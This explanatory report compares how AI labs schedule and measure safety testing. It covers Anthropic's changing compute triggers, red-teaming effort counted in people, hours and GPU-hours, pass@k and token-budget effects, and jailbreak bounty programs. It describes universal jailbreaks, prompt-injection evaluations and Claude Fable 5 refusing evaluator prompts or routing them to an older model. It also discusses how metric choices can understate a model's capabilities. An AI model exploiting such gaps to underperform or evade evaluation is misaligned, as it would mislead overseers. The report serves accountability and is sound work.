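How often a company must test at a given multiple of effective compute depends on what it counts as effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year from about 2018 to May 2024. It adds a factor of 2.8 a year for better algorithms and an "informal estimate" of 3 for post-training (improvements made after the main training phase). Multiplying the three factors gives growth of about 35-fold a year. The number of months between tests is 12 × ln(multiple) ÷ ln(yearly growth).

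| Interval | Physical compute only (4.2-fold a year) | With better algorithms (11.8-fold) | With post-training too (35-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.8 months | 3.4 months | 2.3 months |
| Fourfold | 11.6 months | 6.7 months | 4.7 months |
| Sixfold | 15.0 months | 8.7 months | 6.0 months |

These rates are for the whole field, and a single company's may differ, but they show that the three promises can't be ranked by their multiples alone. If Google DeepMind counted post-training and Anthropic did not, the sixfold promise would require slightly more frequent tests than the fourfold one.

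### Anthropic's interval, version by version

In the October 15, 2024 entry on its policy updates page, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with version 1.0 and admitted that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit (Anthropic, 2026). It said the delay had improved the tests by helping its teams draw out more of the models' capabilities. Version 2.0, which took effect the same day as the entry, extended the limit to six months.

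Three days out of about ninety matter little for safety. Anthropic's more serious admission, on the same page, was that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised. It said its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, and it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Version 2.0 weakened the promise by removing the fixed buffer and lengthening the time limit, and the change log disclosed both changes. The log includes the old and new limits and the reason for the longer one: testing every three months had made teams prioritize frequency over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

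Anthropic kept the fourfold multiple and clarified the starting point. In version 2.2, staff compare a model with the last one that went through a comprehensive assessment. If they compared it only with its immediate predecessor, the company could keep increasing effective compute threefold at a time without ever having to run a test.

Anthropic also changed the definition of effective compute without listing the change in the change log. Version 1.0 included improvements to "pretraining or fine-tuning techniques", where pretraining is the main training phase. A footnote in version 2.2 defines the measure by the performance of "a pretrained model", while fine-tuning and similar improvements fall under the six-month limit because Anthropic had no metric for them. Suppose compute doubles, pretraining becomes 1.5 times as efficient and fine-tuning adds a factor of 1.4. Effective compute grows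 4.2-fold under the first definition and threefold under the second, so the trigger applies only under the first.

Anthropic redefined effective compute without announcing the change, but the redefinition was mild. It published the new definition, called the measurement an open research question and warned that it might replace the metric. Its original example, loss on a test set, probably already reflected pretraining more than fine-tuning.

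Anthropic dropped the multiple in 2026, almost certainly in version 3.0, which took effect in February. Version 3.4 contains no trigger based on effective compute, and the log entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 do not include its removal. In the log, Anthropic describes version 3.0 only as "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to its announcement. There it explains at length why fixed capability thresholds had failed to settle arguments about risk, but it never mentions effective compute or the fourfold interval.

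| Versions | Compute trigger | Time limit | Safety buffer | Change log on this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Fourfold | Test every three months | Sixfold | Not applicable |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Fourfold, later with a narrower definition | Test after six months of accumulated improvements | No fixed size | Longer limit and loss of buffer, with reasons; nothing on the definition |
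| 3.0 to 3.4 (since February 2026) | None | Risk Report every three to six months | No fixed size | "Comprehensive rewrite" |

In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in the change log. One sentence and a link hardly record the deletion of a trigger. Anthropic removed the old words rather than quietly changing their meaning, and it has left the earlier versions online for anyone to compare. But readers had to notice the deletion for themselves. As of May 2026, Anthropic's page offered a redline, a copy with the edits marked, for several minor updates but not for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which had changed the testing schedule.

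The current policy relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic publishes its assessment of the dangers of its models. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model it determines to be "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. For models it uses only internally, it has 30 days to do so after determining that one poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination. The reports cover only models that Anthropic has deployed, publicly or internally, so the promise to test during training at a fixed multiple has no direct successor.

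Anthropic was more open about another number, its threshold for AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. In version 2.2, it expressed this as two years' growth in one, or 35 squared, which it rounded to about 1,000-fold. In version 3.1, it explained that "doubling" referred to progress in AI capabilities, though readers could have taken it to mean researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, it added that the threshold is not met when AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. The company gives its reasoning in the change log and concedes there that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

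Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, 2026, still listed version 3.4 as the current one.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI appears to have moved from testing at multiples of effective compute to testing at releases. In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to measure the capabilities it tracks most closely "during each covered deployment". Outsiders can observe a public release more easily than a doubling of effective compute. But the earlier promise to test at each doubling applied during training, when the company could still stop a run before the model was finished. The introduction to version 2 also mentions tests during development but does not specify a multiple.

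OpenAI said it changed its approach to testing because advances in reasoning let it release better models more often and "without as much training as the previous paradigm". It wanted evaluations that could keep up, with occasional deeper checks. This is a good argument against a trigger that counts only training operations, because such a trigger could miss a large jump in ability. The argument is weaker against effective compute as Anthropic first defined it, because that definition included better fine-tuning.

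OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to "publicly acknowledge" any adjustment of its requirements in response to a rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but the promise covers only that kind of change. OpenAI continues to use and develop the Preparedness Framework, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on legal requirements.

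Google DeepMind's changes to its Frontier Safety Framework do not settle whether it still aims to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute. In version 1, a "pass" condition on its tests flagged that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round. Google DeepMind used the term "alert threshold" in version 2, and the announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), emphasized stronger security. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* identifies two main changes in the 2026 version: a higher security standard and new "Tracked Capability Levels", at which the company begins to assess and reduce a risk before it becomes critical. These levels partly serve the purpose of the old safety buffer, but they are defined by capability and are not tied to a multiple of compute.

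### Rushed tests and missing deadlines

The labs object to fixed intervals partly because a round of tests is only useful if the testers draw out what a model can do, which takes time. A company can evidently meet a deadline with tests that reveal too little. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged "significant under-elicitation", but said the models were far enough from the thresholds that the risk was low.

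A second problem by 2026 was that Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, as the company reported in its announcement of version 3.0. The results no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, but they didn't prove that it was high either, so running the quick tests more often would have added little. Slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

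Critics reply that a schedule without numbers is hard to break. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called version 2.0 weaker than version 1.0. It objected to the promise to check "routinely" whether a comprehensive assessment was due, and called for a commitment to carry one out at least every six months. An Anthropic employee disputed this reading in the comments. Even so, "routinely" specifies no unit of time, so the company could check late without missing a deadline.

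The public lost less in 2026 than some critics claim, because outsiders had never been able to verify a fourfold increase in effective compute, whereas anyone can check whether a Risk Report appears within six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August followed a first report in February. The loss was greater for people with access to internal records, such as the board and the third party that Anthropic hires about once a year to check its compliance with procedures. They could have compared the company's own estimates with a limit of four. Anthropic could admit to being three days late only because it had promised a number of months, and no reviewer could find a comparable lapse in a judgement about which models are "significantly more capable".

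Defenders of version 3.0 prefer a modest promise that Anthropic will keep. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, although many people thought it was binding itself. The research organization GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also judged honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't follow. But GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

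Honesty about constraints justifies abandoning a sixfold buffer that nobody could measure, but it does less to justify dropping the fourfold trigger without mentioning it. Anthropic could have kept a rough estimate as a minimum and added judgement to it. The half-yearly report does not replace the trigger on its own, because at the growth rate in version 2.2, effective compute increases about sixfold in six months, as much as the entire original safety buffer.

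## Counting red-teaming and evaluations in model reports, 2023 to 2026

A testing schedule specifies when a company will examine a model, but not how thoroughly. To judge thoroughness, outsiders rely mostly on system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models (Google calls them model cards). Companies have stated their testing effort in people, hours, days of access, attempts, conversations, organizations and chip time. Readers can't convert one of these units into another without details that companies often leave out.

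### From counting experts to counting chip time

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that more than 50 outside experts had tried to make GPT-4 misbehave before its release. That July, Anthropic said it had spent more than 150 hours red-teaming its models with biosecurity experts. Readers can't tell from these figures which company tested more, because one counts only experts and the other counts only hours.

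OpenAI gave more detail for GPT-4o in August 2024. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked in four phases of 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. The phases add up to 170, so many people must have taken part more than once. Only the 65 people in the last phase worked purely on final candidates for release. One could therefore defensibly say that 65, more than 100, or 170 outsiders tested GPT-4o.

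By 2026, OpenAI's largest figures were for chip time. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI used "over 700,000 A100e GPU hours" to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer many different forbidden requests. An A100e GPU-hour is presumably like an H100-equivalent hour, but based on the older A100 chip. The total equals about 970 A100s running for 30 days. If one H100 does the work of three A100s, OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could have done all of it in about eight minutes.

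Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) put "one measured portion" of the company's automated red-teaming at 200,000 A100e GPU-hours. That figure covers only the compute used by the model under test, and leaves out the models that generated the attacks or helped with them. The 71 percent drop in the headline number therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cut this testing by that much. If the other models used two and a half times as much compute as Astra, this portion alone would come to 700,000 hours.

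OpenAI disclosed the narrower boundary and called the figure a partial accounting, but it didn't restate the July figure on the new basis, so outsiders can't tell whether the effort rose or fell. OpenAI also wrote that more efficient attackers let it test more effectively with the same compute. If so, even a complete count of GPU-hours would not measure how hard a model had been to break.

The 700,000 hours also have no clear end date. OpenAI published the same figure in an earlier version of the GPT-5.6 card, for a limited preview, and said then that testing was continuing. In July the figure was still "over 700,000". In both versions OpenAI called its safeguard testing "more intensive than for any earlier release" but gave no unit for the comparison.

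Anthropic has continued to publish counts of people and hours. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades AI companies on safety, reports that nine biology experts and two chemistry experts red-teamed Claude Opus 4.7. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic said that a bug bounty (a program that pays outsiders for flaws they report) had run to more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes one incident in external testing simply to "a partner".

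Google named three outside organizations that tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access for any outside evaluator was more than two weeks. SecureBio, one of the testers of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, has published exact dates. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers an assessment of biological risks that began 22 days before the model's release.

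| Model | Unit | Figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | People | More than 50 | Hours each person worked |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | People | More than 100, in four overlapping phases | Hours each person worked |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, 2026) | Organizations and days of access | Three named; more than two weeks at the longest | Staff, hours and access for the others |
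| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, 2026) | People | Nine in biology, two in chemistry | Hours each person worked |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | Hours | More than 1,000 in a bug bounty | Number and skill of participants |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, July 2026) | Chip time, organizations and days of access | Over 700,000 A100e GPU-hours; four organizations for more than a month | Staff and hours of human work |
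| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Chip time and organizations | 200,000 A100e GPU-hours for one portion; four organizations | The other portions; length of access |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November 2026) | Days of access, one tester | 22 from first access to release | Staff and hours of human work |

### Why the units do not convert

A hundred people who each test a model for two hours put in 200 person-hours, while ten people who each test it for a hundred hours put in 1,000. The first group has ten times as many people but puts in a fifth of the hours, so which group looks more impressive depends on whether a company reports people or hours.

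Person-hours are a better unit than people, but they don't show how the hours are divided. In two hours, a newcomer can try familiar tricks, perhaps in a language the company's own staff don't speak. A hundred separate two-hour sessions won't produce an attack that takes a week to develop, even though they add up to five working weeks.

The total hours spent on red-teaming predict little about what it will find, as two exercises that Anthropic ran on its jailbreak filters around the start of 2025 show. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months and found no universal jailbreak. In the second, a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours in about a week, and at least one of them found one. Anthropic had changed the filters in between because the earlier version refused too many harmless requests, so the two totals measure attacks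 on different systems.

Anthropic also counted more than 300,000 chat interactions in the public demonstration. That is about one every 44 seconds of work, so an "interaction" was probably a single message rather than a whole conversation.

Testers' skill and access can matter more than the time they spend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing that OpenAI had reported by July, and often developed them within hours. OpenAI had given the institute's testers the wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and live feedback on which filters a prompt had triggered. Testers can do far more in an hour with that information than without it. This also makes the result harder to interpret, since a real attacker would need longer.

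"Hours" can also mean the time a human would need to match what a model did. When UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated attack on a corporate network, it estimated that a human would need about five hours to get as far as the model did. The full exercise would take a person more than ten hours. The five-hour estimate measures the model's ability, not how long testers worked or chips ran.

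The number of days of access depends on the start and end dates used. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated configurations on November 6, and sent its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. The engagement lasted 22 days if counted to the release, or 18 if counted to the final report. SecureBio had only four days of access before delivering its preliminary findings, and seven days with the updated configurations before sending its final report. These figures don't show how many people worked on the evaluation or whether they worked full time.

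SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request in the test. Variants with all the production safeguards refused throughout. The whole engagement lasted 18 days, but SecureBio did not test any one of these configurations for that long.

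OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much safeguards can change a result. Its automated search produced a universal jailbreak, which the company then tried on CyberGym, a set of tasks that involve attacking flaws in real software. The jailbroken model succeeded on 83 percent of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10 percent with the original safeguards on, and none after OpenAI added more safeguards. The sentence "We tested this jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol" could describe any of the three results. Zero is the relevant number for customers on launch day, but it applies only to a jailbreak that OpenAI already knew about.

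Sometimes a tester can't be sure which model answered. The news article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 percent. Those runs would still count as tests of Fable 5, although they revealed little about its abilities.

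Companies also change models after testing them. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the tests and had not mentioned them in the model card's summary. The evidence the Institute lists for the same model includes early results from a laboratory trial in which novices worked with help from AI models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

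When attacks are automated, the number of attempts no longer reflects human effort. Suppose ten people work an eight-hour day and each tries six attacks an hour, for a total of 480 attempts. A script that holds 1,000 conversations at once, at one minute each, makes 600,000 attempts in a ten-hour night. If the company adds the two counts, people account for less than 0.1% of the total. The script may still test the model better, because it can try variations that no person would have the patience for. But it mostly tries the kinds of attack that someone built it to try, and running it for a second night doubles its count without adding new ideas.

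### What counts as one evaluation

A company that gives a model ten attempts at each of 50 tasks can correctly count this as one benchmark, 50 tasks or 500 runs. The number of evaluations it reports for a release can therefore vary by a factor of hundreds without any change in the testing.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of Claude Opus 4.7, for example, used 1,507 tasks from CyberGym, 35 hacking challenges from Cybench with ten trials each, and 50 categories of Firefox crash with five trials each. These can be counted as three benchmarks, 1,592 tasks or, if Anthropic ran each CyberGym task once, 2,107 runs. Cybench supplies 2 percent of the tasks but 17 percent of the runs, so the relative weight of the tests also depends on the unit.

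Companies that name a benchmark do not always run all of its tasks. Google ran five of the seven machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench, leaving out two that require internet access. Anthropic ran 35 Cybench challenges, also a subset. Both omissions may be sensible, since a task that can't run properly produces no information. But a reader who sees only the names will assume that two companies using the same benchmark gave their models the same tasks.

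The count can also fall for reasons unrelated to effort. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged its overlapping "hate" and "harassment" evaluations into one. For GPT-6 Astra, it retired two tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) because recent models scored too well for the results to be useful. Anthropic has kept some tests that its models nearly always pass, to compare new models with old ones. Counting evaluations would therefore lower OpenAI's total for removing redundant or uninformative tests, while giving Anthropic credit for tests that it concedes are largely saturated.

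Some evaluations also have no bearing on the decision to release. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates evaluations "used to assess" a danger level from "additional informational assessments". Only the first kind are supposed to determine which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic ran task-based tests of whether Opus 4.7 could automate AI research, but did not base its official determination on them. Including such tests in the total makes the decision look better supported than it was.

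Incomplete runs can also be counted in more than one way. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests in UK AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-6 Astra's score is 92 percent if the interrupted test counts as a failure and 100 percent if it is excluded. Because all 12 tests took place in one range, a company could list them as 12 evaluations or as one.

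The same choice of unit affects how rare a problem seems. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card reports that one kind of unwanted behavior occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A completion is a single response by the model, and an AI agent may produce hundreds during one task. If a task takes 200 completions and the incidents are spread evenly, a rate of 0.01 percent per completion means that about 2 percent of tasks contain an incident.

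### How attempts and budgets change the score

The number of attempts changes the score as well as the count. The usual measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves each of 50 tasks on 20 percent of attempts has a pass@1 of 20 percent and a pass@10 of 89 percent. But a model that always solves ten of the tasks and never solves the others scores 20 percent on both. Pass@1 alone can't distinguish these models, and a report that switches from pass@1 to pass@10 may show a large improvement when the model hasn't improved.

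A company that runs a task ten times may report pass@10, or it may average the results to get a more reliable estimate of pass@1. The Future of Life Institute's index uses both labels for Anthropic's Cybench test of Opus 4.7. One part of the index describes the test as "pass@10", while another describes it as "pass@1 with 10 trials per challenge" and gives the score as a pass@1 of 96 percent. Both descriptions involve ten runs per challenge, but a pass@10 of 96 percent would be a much weaker result than a pass@1 of 96 percent.

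OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 on hacking challenges using pass@12, estimated from 16 runs of each challenge. The standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of 12 runs that contain at least one success. If the model solved a challenge once in 16 runs, its pass@12 is 12 out of 16, or 75 percent, while its pass@1 is 6 percent. The higher figure is appropriate for a hacker who can try a dozen times and needs to succeed once, but it is badly misleading for someone who needs the model to work on the first try.

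When a test measures safeguards, more attempts make the model look worse. On a benchmark drawn from 1,810 attacks, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra fell for prompt injections at a rate of 8.5 percent with 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts had the same independent chance of working, these figures would correspond to about 0.6 percent and 2.1 percent per attempt. A company could make its model look safer by publishing only the per-attempt rate. OpenAI avoids this by charting results for one, ten and 15 attempts. In another test, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands all n attacks. A model that resists 99 percent of individual attacks would pass that test 37 percent of the time at n = 100.

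The token limit can also change the result of an evaluation. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a limit on them restricts how long it can work. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges with limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens. A model that needs 60 million tokens to complete an attack fails under the lower limit and may succeed under the higher one.

A tester can also divide the same budget in different ways. With 100 million tokens, it can give the model one long run or ten runs of 10 million. If an attack takes 30 million tokens, the long run can find it, but all ten short runs will fail. The company could then report ten failed attempts, which sounds more thorough and reassuring than one successful attempt. This is a particular danger in tests of harmful abilities, because a low score allows the company to release the model with fewer safeguards.

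More computing does not always raise a model's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on Google's cyber tests with Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer, than without it. A company therefore can't assume that the setting that uses the most computing shows the most a model can do. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published curves across several levels of reasoning effort instead of single scores, so readers could see how much each result depended on the setting.

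### The dispute over testing time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups days rather than months to test its newest models for safety. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper also reported complaints that OpenAI was testing earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released.

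OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the versions it tested were essentially the same as those it released.

Both sides may have been right, because they were using different units. The critics counted calendar days, while OpenAI defended the amount of testing done in that time. A computer can now ask in an afternoon a set of questions that would take people weeks. But automation does less to speed up the discovery of problems nobody has thought to test for, because a tester has to notice something odd, form a theory about it and design a new experiment. The account of GPT-4 suggests this can take months, although it comes from one anonymous person.

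OpenAI later reported access periods longer than "days". It told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5.5 was more than two weeks. Four private red-teaming organizations had access to GPT-5.6 from June 3, 2026, which was 36 days before the date on the system card. OpenAI again reported four such organizations for GPT-6 Astra, but did not say in that passage how long they had access. The most recent figure is SecureBio's 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

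These figures do not show that the Financial Times was wrong, or that OpenAI has since changed course. They cover only outside groups, whereas the newspaper's sources were also talking about staff. The figure for GPT-5.5 is a maximum, so other evaluators may have had two days. The people who had a month with GPT-5.6 were trying to get past its safeguards, not measuring what the model can do without them. Comparing testing time in 2023 and 2026 would require figures for the same kind of test, with the same start and end points, in both years.

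The end point matters because models are used before they are released to the public. OpenAI told the Institute that outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended after the model was in broad use inside the company. Meta said that outside testing of its model Muse Spark finished before broad internal use. Three weeks of testing before release may therefore all take place after thousands of employees have started using the model. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment evaluations before internal use and restricted access for "an initial period", but did not give a number of days.

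### What the Future of Life Institute could compare

The Future of Life Institute made the broadest attempt to compare companies' testing in 2026. Its summer index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators, six of them about risk assessment. The evidence runs to June 3 and comes from published documents and a survey that five of the companies answered.

The index works best for differences in kind, which readers can compare without converting any units. It shows, for example, that OpenAI and Meta gave some outside evaluators versions of their models without safety training, while Google switched off only the filters that operate when the model is running. It also records whether testers could publish without the company's approval and whether they faced limits on the number of queries.

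Amounts were much harder to compare. The survey asked for the longest period of continuous access that any outside evaluator had received, in bands from under one week to over five. OpenAI and Google both chose "more than two weeks", which the Institute reads as two to three weeks. Anthropic gave no figure. The question did not cover how many evaluators there were or how long the others had. A company that gave one group 15 days and nine groups one day each would get the same entry as one that gave all ten groups 15 days.

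Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, but the Institute placed OpenAI first, citing its "broader evaluation suite", and two reviewers singled it out as covering the widest range of risks. In the Institute's tables, OpenAI leads if one counts biological and chemical tests, with nine items listed for GPT-5.5 against five each for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it comes last of the three if one counts areas of risk, because it has no entry under manipulation, while the other two companies have entries in all five areas.

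The grades can't settle this, because the Institute let its reviewers weigh the indicators as they saw fit and kept their individual grades confidential. It also acknowledges it could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume official reports were truthful. It found no company that had commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations for the flagship models in the index.

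## Bounties, grants and other sums of money, 2023 to 2026

The sum of money in a safety announcement may be a limit on one payment, a budget, a planned amount or money already received, and one can be hundreds of times larger than another. Sums of money are therefore not necessarily easier to compare than hours or attempts, even though everyone agrees on what a dollar is.

### Maximum, pool and payout

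Suppose a company offers up to $25,000 for each flaw that outsiders report. It receives 200 reports, accepts five and pays $2,000 for each.

| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum per finding | $25,000 | The most the company would pay for one report |
| Reports received | 200 | Everything people sent in, good or bad |
| Paid reports | 5 | Reports that met the company's rules |
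| Median payment | $2,000 | The typical reward for an accepted report |
| Total paid | $10,000 | What the rewards cost the company |
| Total paid per report received | $50 | What the average report earned |

The maximum is two and a half times everything the company paid, and 500 times what the average report earned.

Some organizers announce a total pool instead. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prize money for people who develop ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. That pool could cover 12 prizes of $25,000 or 1,000 prizes of $300, so readers can't compare it with a maximum per finding unless the organizer also publishes how it divides the money.

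On its first day in April 2023, OpenAI's bounty program rewarded 14 findings with an average payout of $1,287.50, according to Pringle (2023). Most earned $200 to $300 but one earned $6,500, so the median would have been a better guide to what a researcher could expect.

### OpenAI's three programs

That first program covers computer security. OpenAI (2023) offered between $200 and $20,000 per finding, and in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) it raised the maximum to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". By then it had rewarded 209 submissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later it had rewarded 417, and the average payment over the previous three months was $590.95, as Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. That average is about 0.6 percent of the maximum. If it held for all 417 findings,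 OpenAI had paid about $246,000 in three years.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced payouts of up to $172,000. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, explains that the base reward for an exceptional finding stayed at $100,000, so the increase in the maximum payout came entirely from bonuses. Rewards for less exceptional findings rose more sharply, with the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupling on average.

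A company can raise the midpoint of its bounty range without paying more. If it widens the range from $500–$1,500 to $500–$7,500, the midpoint rises from $1,000 to $4,000, but the company can go on paying $500. OpenAI did apply its new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward, and promised to make up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days, so the total for November will include money for flaws reported earlier.

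In March 2026 OpenAI opened a separate program for safety flaws, with a maximum reward of $7,500. OpenAI (2026) accepts, for example, prompt injections against a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time, regardless of how much damage it does. Jailbreaks are out of scope, so the number of paid reports doesn't measure how easily people can jailbreak OpenAI's models.

Quinn reported that within days OpenAI had rewarded two findings, at an average of $500. The forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* later counted six, with a recent average of $250, the minimum reward. If the other four each earned $250, OpenAI had paid $2,000 in all. The post dates the program to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it as new in March 2026. The later date would imply a considerably higher rate of payment, with six rewards in a few months instead of most of a year.

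OpenAI's third program pays for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak got answers to all five test questions, with smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion. The application page gives the range as "$0.00 to $25,000.00". In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward for "a universal jailbreak" to $50,000.

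The change from "the first" to "a" matters if several people succeed. With ten successful jailbreaks, OpenAI would owe $50,000 if it pays only the first finder and $500,000 if it pays them all. The July announcement does not specify which rule applies or give a total for past payments. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement, so outsiders depend on OpenAI to publish the results.

### Anthropic's jailbreak bounties

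Anthropic has published more about its bounties for universal jailbreaks, which tested its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content.

In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks against a system it had not yet released. Participants received ten forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail. In this round, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

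So nobody earned the reward for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) does not specify whether the company paid anything for partial results, so the total payout is unknown. Even one full award would have been at most $5 for each hour the group spent.

Anthropic opened the revised version, which needed less compute to run, to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It offered no money at first, but on February 5 it announced $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions by any means and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

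None of the 339 participants got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The other two did not meet its criteria, although they also produced detailed answers to every question. The number of successes is therefore one, two or four, depending on the definition.

Anthropic had advertised $30,000 but paid $55,000 because it decided to reward all four. Under its published terms, the same attacks on the same system would have earned $25,000 less, so the payout reflects Anthropic's generosity as well as the system's weaknesses.

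The number of winners depends on whether a team counts as one winner or several. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts four teams, and Anthropic lists the winner of the $20,000 prize as a single participant but names two people.

The result also depended on an automated grader, which decided whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful. It refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26 percent of all submissions. The company fixed the errors and regraded the two participants who had reached the last question without passing it.

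In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of a newer version. That round ended on May 18, 2025, and four days later the company moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4. The post lists no payouts. By mid-2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

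The maximum reward rose from $15,000 to $35,000, but the two figures are hard to compare because they applied to different systems and different questions. A higher reward may mean that Anthropic takes jailbreaks more seriously, or that they have become harder to find and the company has to offer more to attract people who can find them.

### Google's totals

Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports a total of over $17 million awarded to more than 700 researchers across all its bounty programs, mostly for flaws in products such as Chrome, Android and its cloud services. About $890,000 of this, or 5 percent, was for AI.

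News organizations disagree about what the $890,000 includes. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes all of it to Google's dedicated AI program. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* calls it the total for all AI-related rewards and attributes $350,000 to the program. The German site heise online gives the same total but attributes $390,000 to the program. TechRadar and heise online are more likely to be right that the $890,000 covers more than the program, because the program only started in October 2025, and Google had already paid out over $400,000 at an invitation-only event in Tokyo that April.

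Google wrote that participants in Tokyo filed more than 70 reports. TechRadar described these as 70 "valid" reports, which is a different quantity unless Google accepted every one.

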